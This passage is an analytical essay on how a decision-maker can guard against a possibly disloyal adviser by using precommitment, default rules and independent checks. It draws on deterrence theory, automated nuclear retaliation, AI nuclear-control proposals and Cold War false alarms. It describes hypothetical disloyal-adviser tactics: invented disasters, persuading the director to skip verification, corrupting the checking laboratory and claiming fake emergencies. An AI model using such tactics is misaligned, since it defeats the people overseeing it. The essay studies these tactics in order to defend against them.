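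The adviser can also invent a disaster. When the director's screen shows "launch" and *a* is 0.9, launching is worth −1.70. The adviser might add that holding tonight could set off failures that would lose 10 million. Even if the director gives this story a one in a million chance, holding now has an expected loss of 10, so she should apparently launch. If she lowers the probability to one in a billion, the adviser can raise the loss to 10 billion. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

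The director can resist such a story without ignoring small probabilities in general, because an adviser can easily exaggerate the size of a disaster. A loyal adviser would discover a disaster like this on perhaps one night in a million, but a disloyal one could claim to have found one whenever it was useful. If a disloyal adviser would tell the story on one night in ten, hearing it cuts the odds that the adviser is loyal from 9:1 to about 1:11,000. Unless an independent source confirms the story, it is much better evidence of disloyalty than of danger.

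## When does it help to bind oneself in advance?

The director's plan, worth 0.45, is to wait a week for the outside laboratory and launch only if the adviser and the laboratory both recommend launching. She could simply intend to follow this plan, or she could precommit, for example by giving the only launch key to a colleague with orders to keep it until the laboratory approves. Precommitment removes options, and someone who expects to choose well later has no obvious reason to want that.

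### Why the best rule may need no binding

Dworczak and Smolin first assume that the person fixes her rule before the adviser reports, then prove that committing in advance makes no difference. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which a disloyal adviser gains whatever she loses. When the number of possible reports is finite, such a game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At the saddle point, her rule is also the best response to each report as it arrives, so she would make the same decision if she had no rule and used Bayes' theorem to assess the report.

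The operator who buys reserve power, for instance, treats a report of 0.99 as 0.76. She has no reason to wish she could believe the report more once it arrives, because disloyal advisers in this game spread their lies so that the correct probability after any report above 0.76 is exactly 0.76.

If a disloyal adviser always reports the reverse of the truth, the director's plan also has her do what she would have chosen anyway at each step. The adviser's recommendation alone doesn't justify a launch, so she waits. Once the laboratory also approves, a launch is justified, and she goes ahead.

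This assumes that the adviser influences her only through its recommendation, that she wants the same things on the night as she did when she made the plan, and that nobody else changes their behavior because of what they expect her to do. If any of these assumptions fails, binding herself in advance can help a great deal.

### Being talked out of a good plan

*The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a passage from Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors who hear them never get home. Ulysses is told to stop his companions' ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him up. He can't rely on his judgement at the time, because the song will change it.

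An adviser that can send arguments as well as a one-word recommendation might have a similar effect. Suppose a disloyal adviser could persuade the director to skip the laboratory half the time, perhaps with a convincing story about the old grid. When launching is wrong and the adviser is disloyal, she would then launch with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, up from 0.1. The plan would be worth

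0.648 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 99 = 0.648 − 1.089 = −0.44.

If a colleague holds the key and follows his orders, the value returns to 0.45. The plan stops being worth following once a disloyal adviser can persuade her about a quarter of the time. If she knows she is this persuadable and cannot bind herself, she should abandon the plan and hold, which has a value of zero.

She loses very little by refusing to listen. A loyal adviser that could also persuade her half the time would save some good launches that the laboratory would have blocked by mistake. That would add only 0.036, compared with the 0.89 she loses to disloyal persuasion.

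Handing over the key is only one way to bind a decision-maker in advance. The agency could require a waiting period before any change of plan takes effect, or make her defend each exception in public. It could also limit the adviser's output to a single word, which would leave her with all her powers but prevent the adviser's arguments from reaching her.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who orders them to tie him up or the one who later wants them to let him go. A natural answer is to trust the Ulysses who spoke before the Sirens started singing. The director's colleague could likewise follow the earlier order, but only if the adviser had not influenced it.

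Suppose a disloyal adviser helped to write the rule and suggested a laboratory whose report it controls 30 per cent of the time. Launching when the adviser and the laboratory both approve is then worth −0.08. A director who discovered the link could go back to holding, unless she had bound herself to launch on those two approvals. Any rule she binds herself to should therefore forbid launching without specified evidence, but never require launching once she has it.

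People can also bind each other. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, the opening of a book on precommitment, Elster (2000) explains why he changed his mind about constitutions. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected to his earlier work, arguing that in politics people try to bind only others. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A launch rule that this year's board writes for next year's board may protect the new members from a persuasive adviser, or it may just stop them from overriding the old members' preferences.

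### A plan that one will later want to abandon

People can also abandon a good plan without being deceived. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that understands the economy and never changes its goals can still do worse by making the best choice at every moment than by following a fixed rule.

One example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses exist, protecting them is the best thing to do. People know this in advance, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents work similarly. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone use it freely, but if inventors expected that, there would be fewer inventions.

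The mathematics is short. Let x be what people do early on, π the policy the government chooses later, and S the benefit to society. The total effect of the later policy is

(effect of π on S with x fixed) + (effect of π on x) × (effect of x on S).

The best plan accounts for both terms. A government that chooses π when the time comes ignores the second term, because x has already happened. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy "consistent" because the government has no reason to depart from it at any stage. But it is worse than the best plan unless the second term is zero.

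Their main application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expect. If people expect stable prices, the government is tempted to surprise them with inflation. People foresee this and expect inflation, so the country ends up with higher prices and no drop in unemployment.

The agency could have this problem with its suppliers. Suppose a wrong launch would lose only 3, so launching without any check is worth 0.2. At some expense, the supplier could build the new grid system in a form that a laboratory can verify completely. The agency would then launch only when launching was right, which is worth 0.8. But if the supplier expects the agency to launch an unverifiable system anyway, it has no reason to pay for this. A rule against launching unverified systems gives it a reason, provided the agency can't go back on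 the rule. If the supplier still builds an unverifiable system, keeping to the rule means the agency gives up the 0.2 it would have gained by launching.

Binding oneself in this way is useful only when giving in would be tempting. At her actual stakes, the director doesn't need the rule, because launching without any check is worth −19 and everyone can see that she would refuse.

### Changing what other people do

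Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its opponent may have to. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later look back at that work, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it constantly in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

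A rule set in advance could help the director against an adviser that creates its own deadlines. If a recommendation counts as "hold" unless the laboratory has had a week to examine it, a disloyal adviser gains nothing by delivering it late. The adviser has to know about the rule and believe it will be enforced, since a secret rule can't change its behaviour. For a similar reason, the testing scheme of Chen and colleagues can make disloyal systems behave well only if the tester cannot change her passing standard.

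Publishing a rule also shows an enemy what to attack. If everyone knows which laboratory will do the check, and a disloyal adviser can gain complete control of it, the plan's value falls to 0.648 − 1.98 = −1.33. Suppose instead that there are five suitable laboratories and the adviser can corrupt only one. If the director picks one at random at the last moment, the plan is worth 0.09. She can therefore announce the procedure in advance and still leave the choice of laboratory to chance.

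### What a rule costs when it doesn't fit the case

Whoever writes a rule can't foresee every situation. Suppose that on one night in a hundred, waiting for the laboratory really would lose 20 that an immediate launch would save. A rule without exceptions would reduce the plan's average value by 0.2, from 0.45 to 0.25. That is still much better than letting the director make exceptions whenever the adviser persuades her. But if such emergencies were five times as common, the reduction would be 1, and the agency would need some way to make exceptions.

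Economists have studied this trade-off for savings. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) models a person who expects to learn more about her future needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and under some conditions that is the only restriction it needs.

A launch rule can work the same way. The agency worries that the director will be tempted to launch on too little evidence, so the rule can set a minimum and leave her free to demand more. She may not launch unless the adviser and the laboratory both approve, but she may still hold if they do, perhaps because something about the case seems odd. A minimum is itself dangerous when holding could also be catastrophic, as it might be for the commander who sees a missile warning, because an enemy could attack in a way that only one sensor can detect.

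Kydland and Prescott want rules that are slow to change and simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. They make an exception for emergencies, which is reasonable for an economy because many people can see for themselves whether there is a crisis. But the director may have only the adviser's word that there is an emergency, and a disloyal adviser will claim there is one to get around the rule.

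### Threats that nobody should carry out

A director who keeps to a rule against launching may miss a good launch, but carrying out a threat can be far worse. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because spies or leaks would reveal it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and protect nobody at home, so the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

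Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would do another 100. Without any threat of retaliation, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, so the expected harm is 10. A bluff that the enemy only partly believes lowers the chance to 3 per cent and the expected harm to 3. A sincere intention to retaliate lowers the chance to 1 per cent, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The sincere intention has the lowest expected harm of the three, even though acting on it would double the harm from an attack.

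Kavka drew three paradoxes from cases like this. First, it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. Second, a rational and good person can't form that intention, because what she intends to do depends on her reasons for doing it, and here all the decisive reasons are against. Her excellent reasons to *have* the intention aren't enough. Third, it might therefore be right for her to corrupt herself, for instance through re-education that would make her put revenge above innocent lives.

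Kavka thought that few real cases would fit his description exactly, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. But he noted that strategists often say nuclear deterrence works only if the country really means to retaliate. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka about rationality, arguing that if it is rational to adopt such an intention, it is rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka but praised Gauthier for separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from the many ordinary ones.

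The director's promise to hold is one of the ordinary cases. She keeps it by doing nothing, and if holding is safe, she gives up a gain of at most 1. Other people can therefore believe her without her having to become a worse person or build a machine.

### Handing the threat to a machine

Kavka mentioned that a defender who doubts his own resolve can pass control of retaliation to people who badly want revenge, or to a machine. A machine can't reconsider, so the country doesn't have to corrupt anybody. But its leaders must make the whole decision when they switch the machine on, before they know the circumstances.

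The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it automatically transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer operating the system, who made the final choice. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leadership.

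A guarantee like that can make a false alarm less dangerous. For the commander who may be under attack, waiting for confirmation was worth 0.8 − 80w, where w is the chance that a real attack would destroy the means of responding before the commander could use them. If a response is guaranteed, w is zero, and the commander has no reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter attacks on Washington.

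Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation as a tool of blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war over a border dispute is hard to believe, because the country that carried it out would probably be destroyed in return. The threat might be easier to believe if a computer would carry it out automatically. They tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a system would attack automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that people would control the weapons as usual.

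Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament did not, on average, find it more believable, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made some of them more cautious.

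Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest. They also told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that, which is the hardest step. It would be very unlikely to show them the code, in case they found a weakness, and it would have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if no one is certain of it. A leader who is losing a war, or who is known not to trust his own generals, might also seem quite capable of building such a system.

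They conclude that NATO countries should not do this. Early-warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War, and people caught them. Hackers could try to start a war between two of their enemies. An opaque AI system would be harder to predict than Perimeter, which followed fixed rules, and operators tend to trust computers too much.

In the invented example, the sincere threat was better than the bluff by only 1 unit. If a machine makes the threat sincere, and a false launch would do 200 units of harm by provoking retaliation, a 0.5 per cent chance of a false launch cancels the benefit. The total chance has to include false launches caused by software faults, deceived sensors, intruders or a disloyal controller. Anyone who defends automated retaliation needs a reason to think that this total is below 0.5 per cent, and the leaders' resolve does not provide one.

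### Who has to prove what

Organisations can also lose a good rule without anyone openly changing it. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against the launch. Cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints, and the engineers did not want to fly below 53°F (12°C), the coldest conditions they had experience of. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it after discussing it among themselves. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

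Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, later told the presidential commission on the accident how the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol was used to showing NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night it ended up trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. There had been too few cold launches to prove either case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument.

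Nobody involved had to be disloyal for this to happen. A disloyal adviser would find it very useful, though, as the director's example shows. Suppose that under pressure her plan turned into launching unless the adviser and the laboratory both said "hold". The evidence would be the same, but the new rule would be worth

0.8 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.19 × 99 = 0.792 − 3.762 = −2.97.

The plan's value also depends on how she treats inconclusive reports. If one laboratory report in three is inconclusive, the plan is worth 0.30 when she counts those reports as "hold", and −0.12 when she counts them as no objection and lets the adviser decide. If her rule covers only clear reports, whoever argues best on the night will decide how to treat an inconclusive one.

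### A pledge to pause

Keeping a promise is harder when a competitor benefits from it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, used to have a policy of pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

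The company argued that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. Critics objected that the pledge should have withstood exactly this competitive pressure. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

Anthropic's argument is serious, because the value of a pause depends on what other companies do. But that was already true when Anthropic made the pledge, so the argument is a better reason never to promise an unconditional pause than to withdraw the promise later. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as an employee deciding where to work, was like the people in Kydland and Prescott's model, who act on the policy they expect. The pledge was never very binding, because the company could rewrite the policy by itself.

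A conditional promise can be stronger than an unconditional one if the condition removes the reason for breaking it. "We will pause if our competitors do" is easier to keep than "we will pause whatever happens", and it may give the competitors a reason to join. This only works if someone else can tell whether the condition holds. A company that judges for itself whether its lead is significant has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. Companies can stop without having promised to, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026, but outsiders can't plan on it.

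### Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the legally non-binding principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

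American and Chinese experts tried to extend it in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Otherwise, the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack or lost control of a machine.

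Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when the two presidents met later that month. Afterwards, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel helps only if someone answers it, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

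The promise is hard to check. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a legally binding treaty among more of the nuclear powers, and want each country to write the ban into its own law as well, but they accept that verifying compliance may be impossible. A treaty would still mean worse consequences for a country caught breaking the promise.

"Human control" can mean very little. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition, because otherwise both could use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. An officer who sees only the word "attack" on a screen and has two minutes to respond is formally in control, but his position is much like that of the director with her one-word recommendation. For this reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough.

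Promises about the conditions under which officers decide would be easier to check. A country could promise that its officers will see each sensor's reading separately and have a minimum time to decide, and that no software can send a launch order without them. Inspectors could check much of this by watching exercises and reading procedures, without looking at any code. Rivals may never allow such inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal for independent fail-safe reviews is more realistic because each country could appoint reviewers it trusts with its secrets.

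Even those reviewers would need new methods. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that either assumption still holds. It adds that the people who build frontier AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

### What to write into the rule

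The director's rule should first state what evidence she needs, in terms that leave the adviser little room to argue. Instead of asking for "adequate independent review", it could require the adviser and a laboratory drawn by lot from a specified list to approve the same version of the system. The rule should also require the laboratory to disclose every version it has examined.

If emergencies are common enough to justify exceptions, the rule has to name the people who can grant them. Suppose every exception needs the consent of two people, and a disloyal adviser can persuade each of them half the time, independently. The adviser would persuade both a quarter of the time, and the plan would be worth almost exactly zero. If three people had to consent, the plan would be worth 0.23. It is more effective to choose people the adviser can't reach, and never to show them its account of the emergency.

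The agency should choose the default as carefully as the evidence it requires. Whenever holding is safe, a missing, late or inconclusive report should count as "hold", and the agency should word the rule so that nobody can demand proof of danger before holding. If holding might also be disastrous, the agency has to decide beforehand which mistake it would rather make, while it still has time to ask people other than the adviser.

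The rule's strength also depends on who holds the key. If the director keeps it, she can still break the rule. If she gives it to one colleague, the adviser could persuade him or the intruder could bribe him. Requiring two keys for a launch, held by different people, is safer, just as requiring two checks to approve is safer than relying on one. Neither key should depend on software that the adviser or its supplier maintains.

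None of this binds the new grid system once it is running. If the director wants limits on what the system may do next year, she has to get them built in before she launches.

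## How have people decided in practice?

Officers watching for nuclear attack have faced a problem much like the director's. Computer displays showed incoming missiles, and the officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. Four such alarms are documented well enough to compare. Researchers have also tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice and how well they predict what a machine would do for them.

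### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed more than 200 missiles on their way from Soviet submarines. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning on. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon, its backup command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. This made it look like more than a local glitch, but the false data on all four displays came from the same computer system, so their agreement wasn't evidence that the attack was real.

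Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. The early-warning satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles, though both were working normally. The officers got this information directly from the sensors, not through the part of the system that was showing the attack. They concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

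When a working sensor detects nothing, that can be very strong evidence against an attack. Suppose the satellites would miss a launch of 200 missiles one time in 1,000. An officer who saw the display and put the chance of an attack at 50% should have lowered it to about one in 1,000 once the satellites showed nothing.

Even so, six minutes could use up most or all of the time a president had to decide. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Gates also described how William Odom, a military assistant, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a launch of about 250 missiles, then rang back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but wanted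 confirmation before calling the president. A minute before Brzezinski meant to make that call, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to one of the false alarms of June 1980.

Ten fighters took off during the 1979 alarm, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter wasn't on board. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces also responded. Brown wrote that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear force. According to Wright, bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were put on heightened alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and could ask the commanders, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

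Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported after four months of work that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD responded by moving software testing to a separate building, away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. This was sensible because it removed the opportunity for the mistake, whoever or whatever had made it.

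### Random twos

In 1980, a different fault put false missile warnings on American screens three times in ten days. The first time, on 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles and the backup command centre's showed 9,000. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that both displays cleared within seconds and nobody acted.

The second alarm, on 3 June, lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents, which differ on some details, so the times below are approximate.

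| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC tells the crews to stop the engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
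| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
| 02:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Soon after the first conference began, the display showed 220 missiles that had all already landed. Nothing had exploded, so this was a very clear sign of a fault. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that every command post was convinced the data were wrong. Yet ten minutes later the duty officer raised the level of the conference, which caused the Pacific aircraft to take off. Hart and Goldwater described the higher conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction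 calls this explanation far too generous, since announcing that there was no threat didn't require a more serious conference.

SAC's decision to start the engines is easier to defend. Brown explained that SAC takes this precaution even when it knows the data are ambiguous, so that its bombers can survive if the attack is real. Under the launch threshold formula, this can be reasonable even when an attack is unlikely. If starting the engines in a false alarm lost 1 unit of value, and starting them in a real attack saved 999, starting them would be worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack was above one in 1,000. Crews can also switch the engines off, as they did about two minutes later.

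A step that one side can reverse may still provoke the other. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might go on alert themselves and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

After the 3 June alarm, engineers installed a program to catch the error if it came back. They also restored the computers to that night's configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the error came back, and the program failed to catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although its officers had just learned that the display was unreliable. NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

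The cause was apparently a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working, and with no missiles to report, each message should have contained only zeros. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. That fault doesn't explain the 6 missiles on one display on 6 June or the 9,000 on 28 May. Brown also later told Carter that engineers couldn't make the suspected circuit fail again.

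NORAD's own display received its information by a different route and never showed the false missiles, so one telephone call could settle whether an attack was under way. Afterwards NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command centres kept a voice line open so they could compare displays immediately.

Brown was reassured that people were part of the system, and he thought its safeguards had worked well. The 2023 reconstruction concludes nearly the opposite, that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing. Officers who could see that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers, because their checklists covered what to do about missiles on the screen. No checklist had an option for an officer who didn't trust the display and couldn't explain what it showed. Both views fit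 the facts, since people did prevent anything irreversible but took half an hour to act on something most of them had known almost from the start.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm reported a missile launch from the United States, and four more followed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different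 angle.

Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He decided it was false, mainly because it showed five missiles and he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack.

Petrov's inference from the number of missiles follows Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of all false alarms in such a system would show five missiles or fewer, but only one in 1,000 American first strikes would begin with so few. A count that low is then 500 times as likely in a false alarm as in a first strike. If Petrov had thought an attack as likely as not before he considered the number, the probability of an attack would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent once he took it into account.

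He had good reason to start lower than that. If the satellites produced one false alarm a year and the chance of a surprise attack in that tense year was 1 in 100, the odds that an alarm was real were already only 1 to 100. The count would lower them to 1 to 50,000. American experience also supports a low starting point. In 1979 and 1980, sensor detections led to more than 3,000 conferences between the command centres, and none of the detected events was an attack on the United States.

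The weak point is the assumption about how a war would begin. Soviet leaders in those years particularly feared a strike aimed at destroying the leadership, and such a strike could conceivably begin with only a few missiles. If one first strike in ten began with five missiles or fewer, a count that low would be only five times as likely under a false alarm as under a real attack. An officer who had considered the two equally likely before seeing the count would still put the chance of an attack at 17 per cent.

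Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, gives several other reasons for Petrov's doubt. The system had been rushed into service, and he had spent weeks fixing faults in its main computer. The console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he didn't think the system could reach that rating under the conditions. Poor weather prevented anyone from confirming the launches by telescope, and radar hadn't confirmed them either.

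The missing radar signal was weaker evidence than it sounds. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at about 30 minutes for Soviet satellites and about 15 for radars, so the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Chatham House puts the time available for checks at 8 to 15 minutes, so the best check, radar, might have come too late to help.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50". If that was his view after considering everything, the probabilities alone don't explain his decision, but the stakes may. If he had called a real attack false, his superiors would have lost some minutes of warning, until the radars picked up the missiles. If he had confirmed a false one, they could have issued a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. With even odds, he was right to risk the mistake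 that other people could still correct.

Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests. He could not launch anything himself. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader. Chatham House adds that Soviet policy was probably to launch only when an attack was under way, and not on a warning alone.

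Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own account. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, and Chatham House relies mainly on interviews he gave afterwards. By then he knew he had been right, which makes it hard for anyone to remember how unsure they were. He also believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment, so he had a reason to emphasise its flaws.

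The published accounts differ on important details. Chatham House says that Petrov checked other satellites and that their readings matched the first. Forden and colleagues describe satellites that took turns, with one watching the American missile fields that night. If several satellites at different angles did report the launches, reflected sunlight is a less convincing explanation, and Petrov had more evidence of a real attack than the simple story implies. It is also unclear whether the alarm went to the general staff automatically. The position of the sun independently supports the claim that the satellite's warning was false, but nobody can independently check what Petrov was thinking.

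### A real rocket and a lost letter

The alarm of 25 January 1995 was different because the radar had detected a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On radar at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Russian officers also considered that a single missile might be meant to blind their radars before a larger attack, so the argument that nobody starts a war with so few missiles was less reassuring than it had been in 1983.

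On 21 December, Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, giving the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall and a launch window of 15 January to 10 February. The letter would have explained the rocket, but it never reached the radar operators. The Russian foreign ministry may have failed to pass it on, or it may have got lost in the post.

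The alarm went far up the chain of command. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each received a nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch. Some experts doubt this. Chatham House reports one account in which officials staged the use of the briefcase the next day so that Yeltsin could show that his forces were ready. There are too few official documents to establish when he learned of the rocket or how long he would have had to decide.

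Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the launch the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but reports that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake and stood down. Russia's working satellites covered the American missile fields, and a surprise attack was already unlikely because relations with the United States were fairly good.

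An enemy could announce a scientific launch to cover an attack, so a letter like Norway's is only as reliable as its sender. But Norway's letter included where the rocket would come down, and radar operators can check that prediction by tracking the rocket, without trusting Norway.

### If the alarm had come from an enemy

None of these systems was disloyal. The false alarms came from test data, a broken chip, a letter that went astray and, probably, sunlight. Errors in the alarms often showed that they were false. Nobody had designed the reports of 220 missiles that had already landed, or of five missiles, too few for a first strike, to deceive anyone. An adversary trying to cause a launch would have sent a more convincing report.

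The 1979 alarm shows how much harder that would be. Engineers had written the simulated attack to look real, and Wright stresses that operators saw the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Petrov's test would have been useless against it, because if a false alarm and a real attack both show 200 missiles, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an officer can't use the count to tell them apart.

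The 1979 alarm was exposed as false because satellites and radars unaffected by the error detected no attack. An intruder would want to falsify their data as well, or act while they were detecting real launches. According to GAO, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands on 15 March 1980, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. That launch alone led commanders to call a threat assessment conference. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that a computer fault during such a test could have been far more dangerous than the same fault when no missiles were being launched.

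If there were ten such launches a year, and each launch and each false alarm lasted half an hour, an accidental alarm would overlap with a launch about one time in 900. But an enemy who could insert false data at will could wait for a launch. Sensor evidence that nearly rules out a broken chip is therefore weaker at ruling out an intruder who can choose the time.

An enemy could also try to make officers ignore a real attack. The earlier example assumed one false alarm a year and a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year. If an enemy could cause 50 false alarms a year, the chance that any one alarm was real would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. Officers who dismissed the alarms would be reasoning correctly, and the warning system would be almost useless even though it could still detect every missile. The Secretary of Defense worried about a similar effect in 1980, and told Carter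 he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

Hart and Goldwater also considered sabotage. They noticed an air of confusion after the alarm of 3 June and feared that an adversary might feed stray data into the system to confuse everybody. But according to the 2023 reconstruction, training officers to expect this could distort their judgement. An officer who expects sabotage may mistake a broken chip for the start of an attack.

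### The alarms that nobody can study

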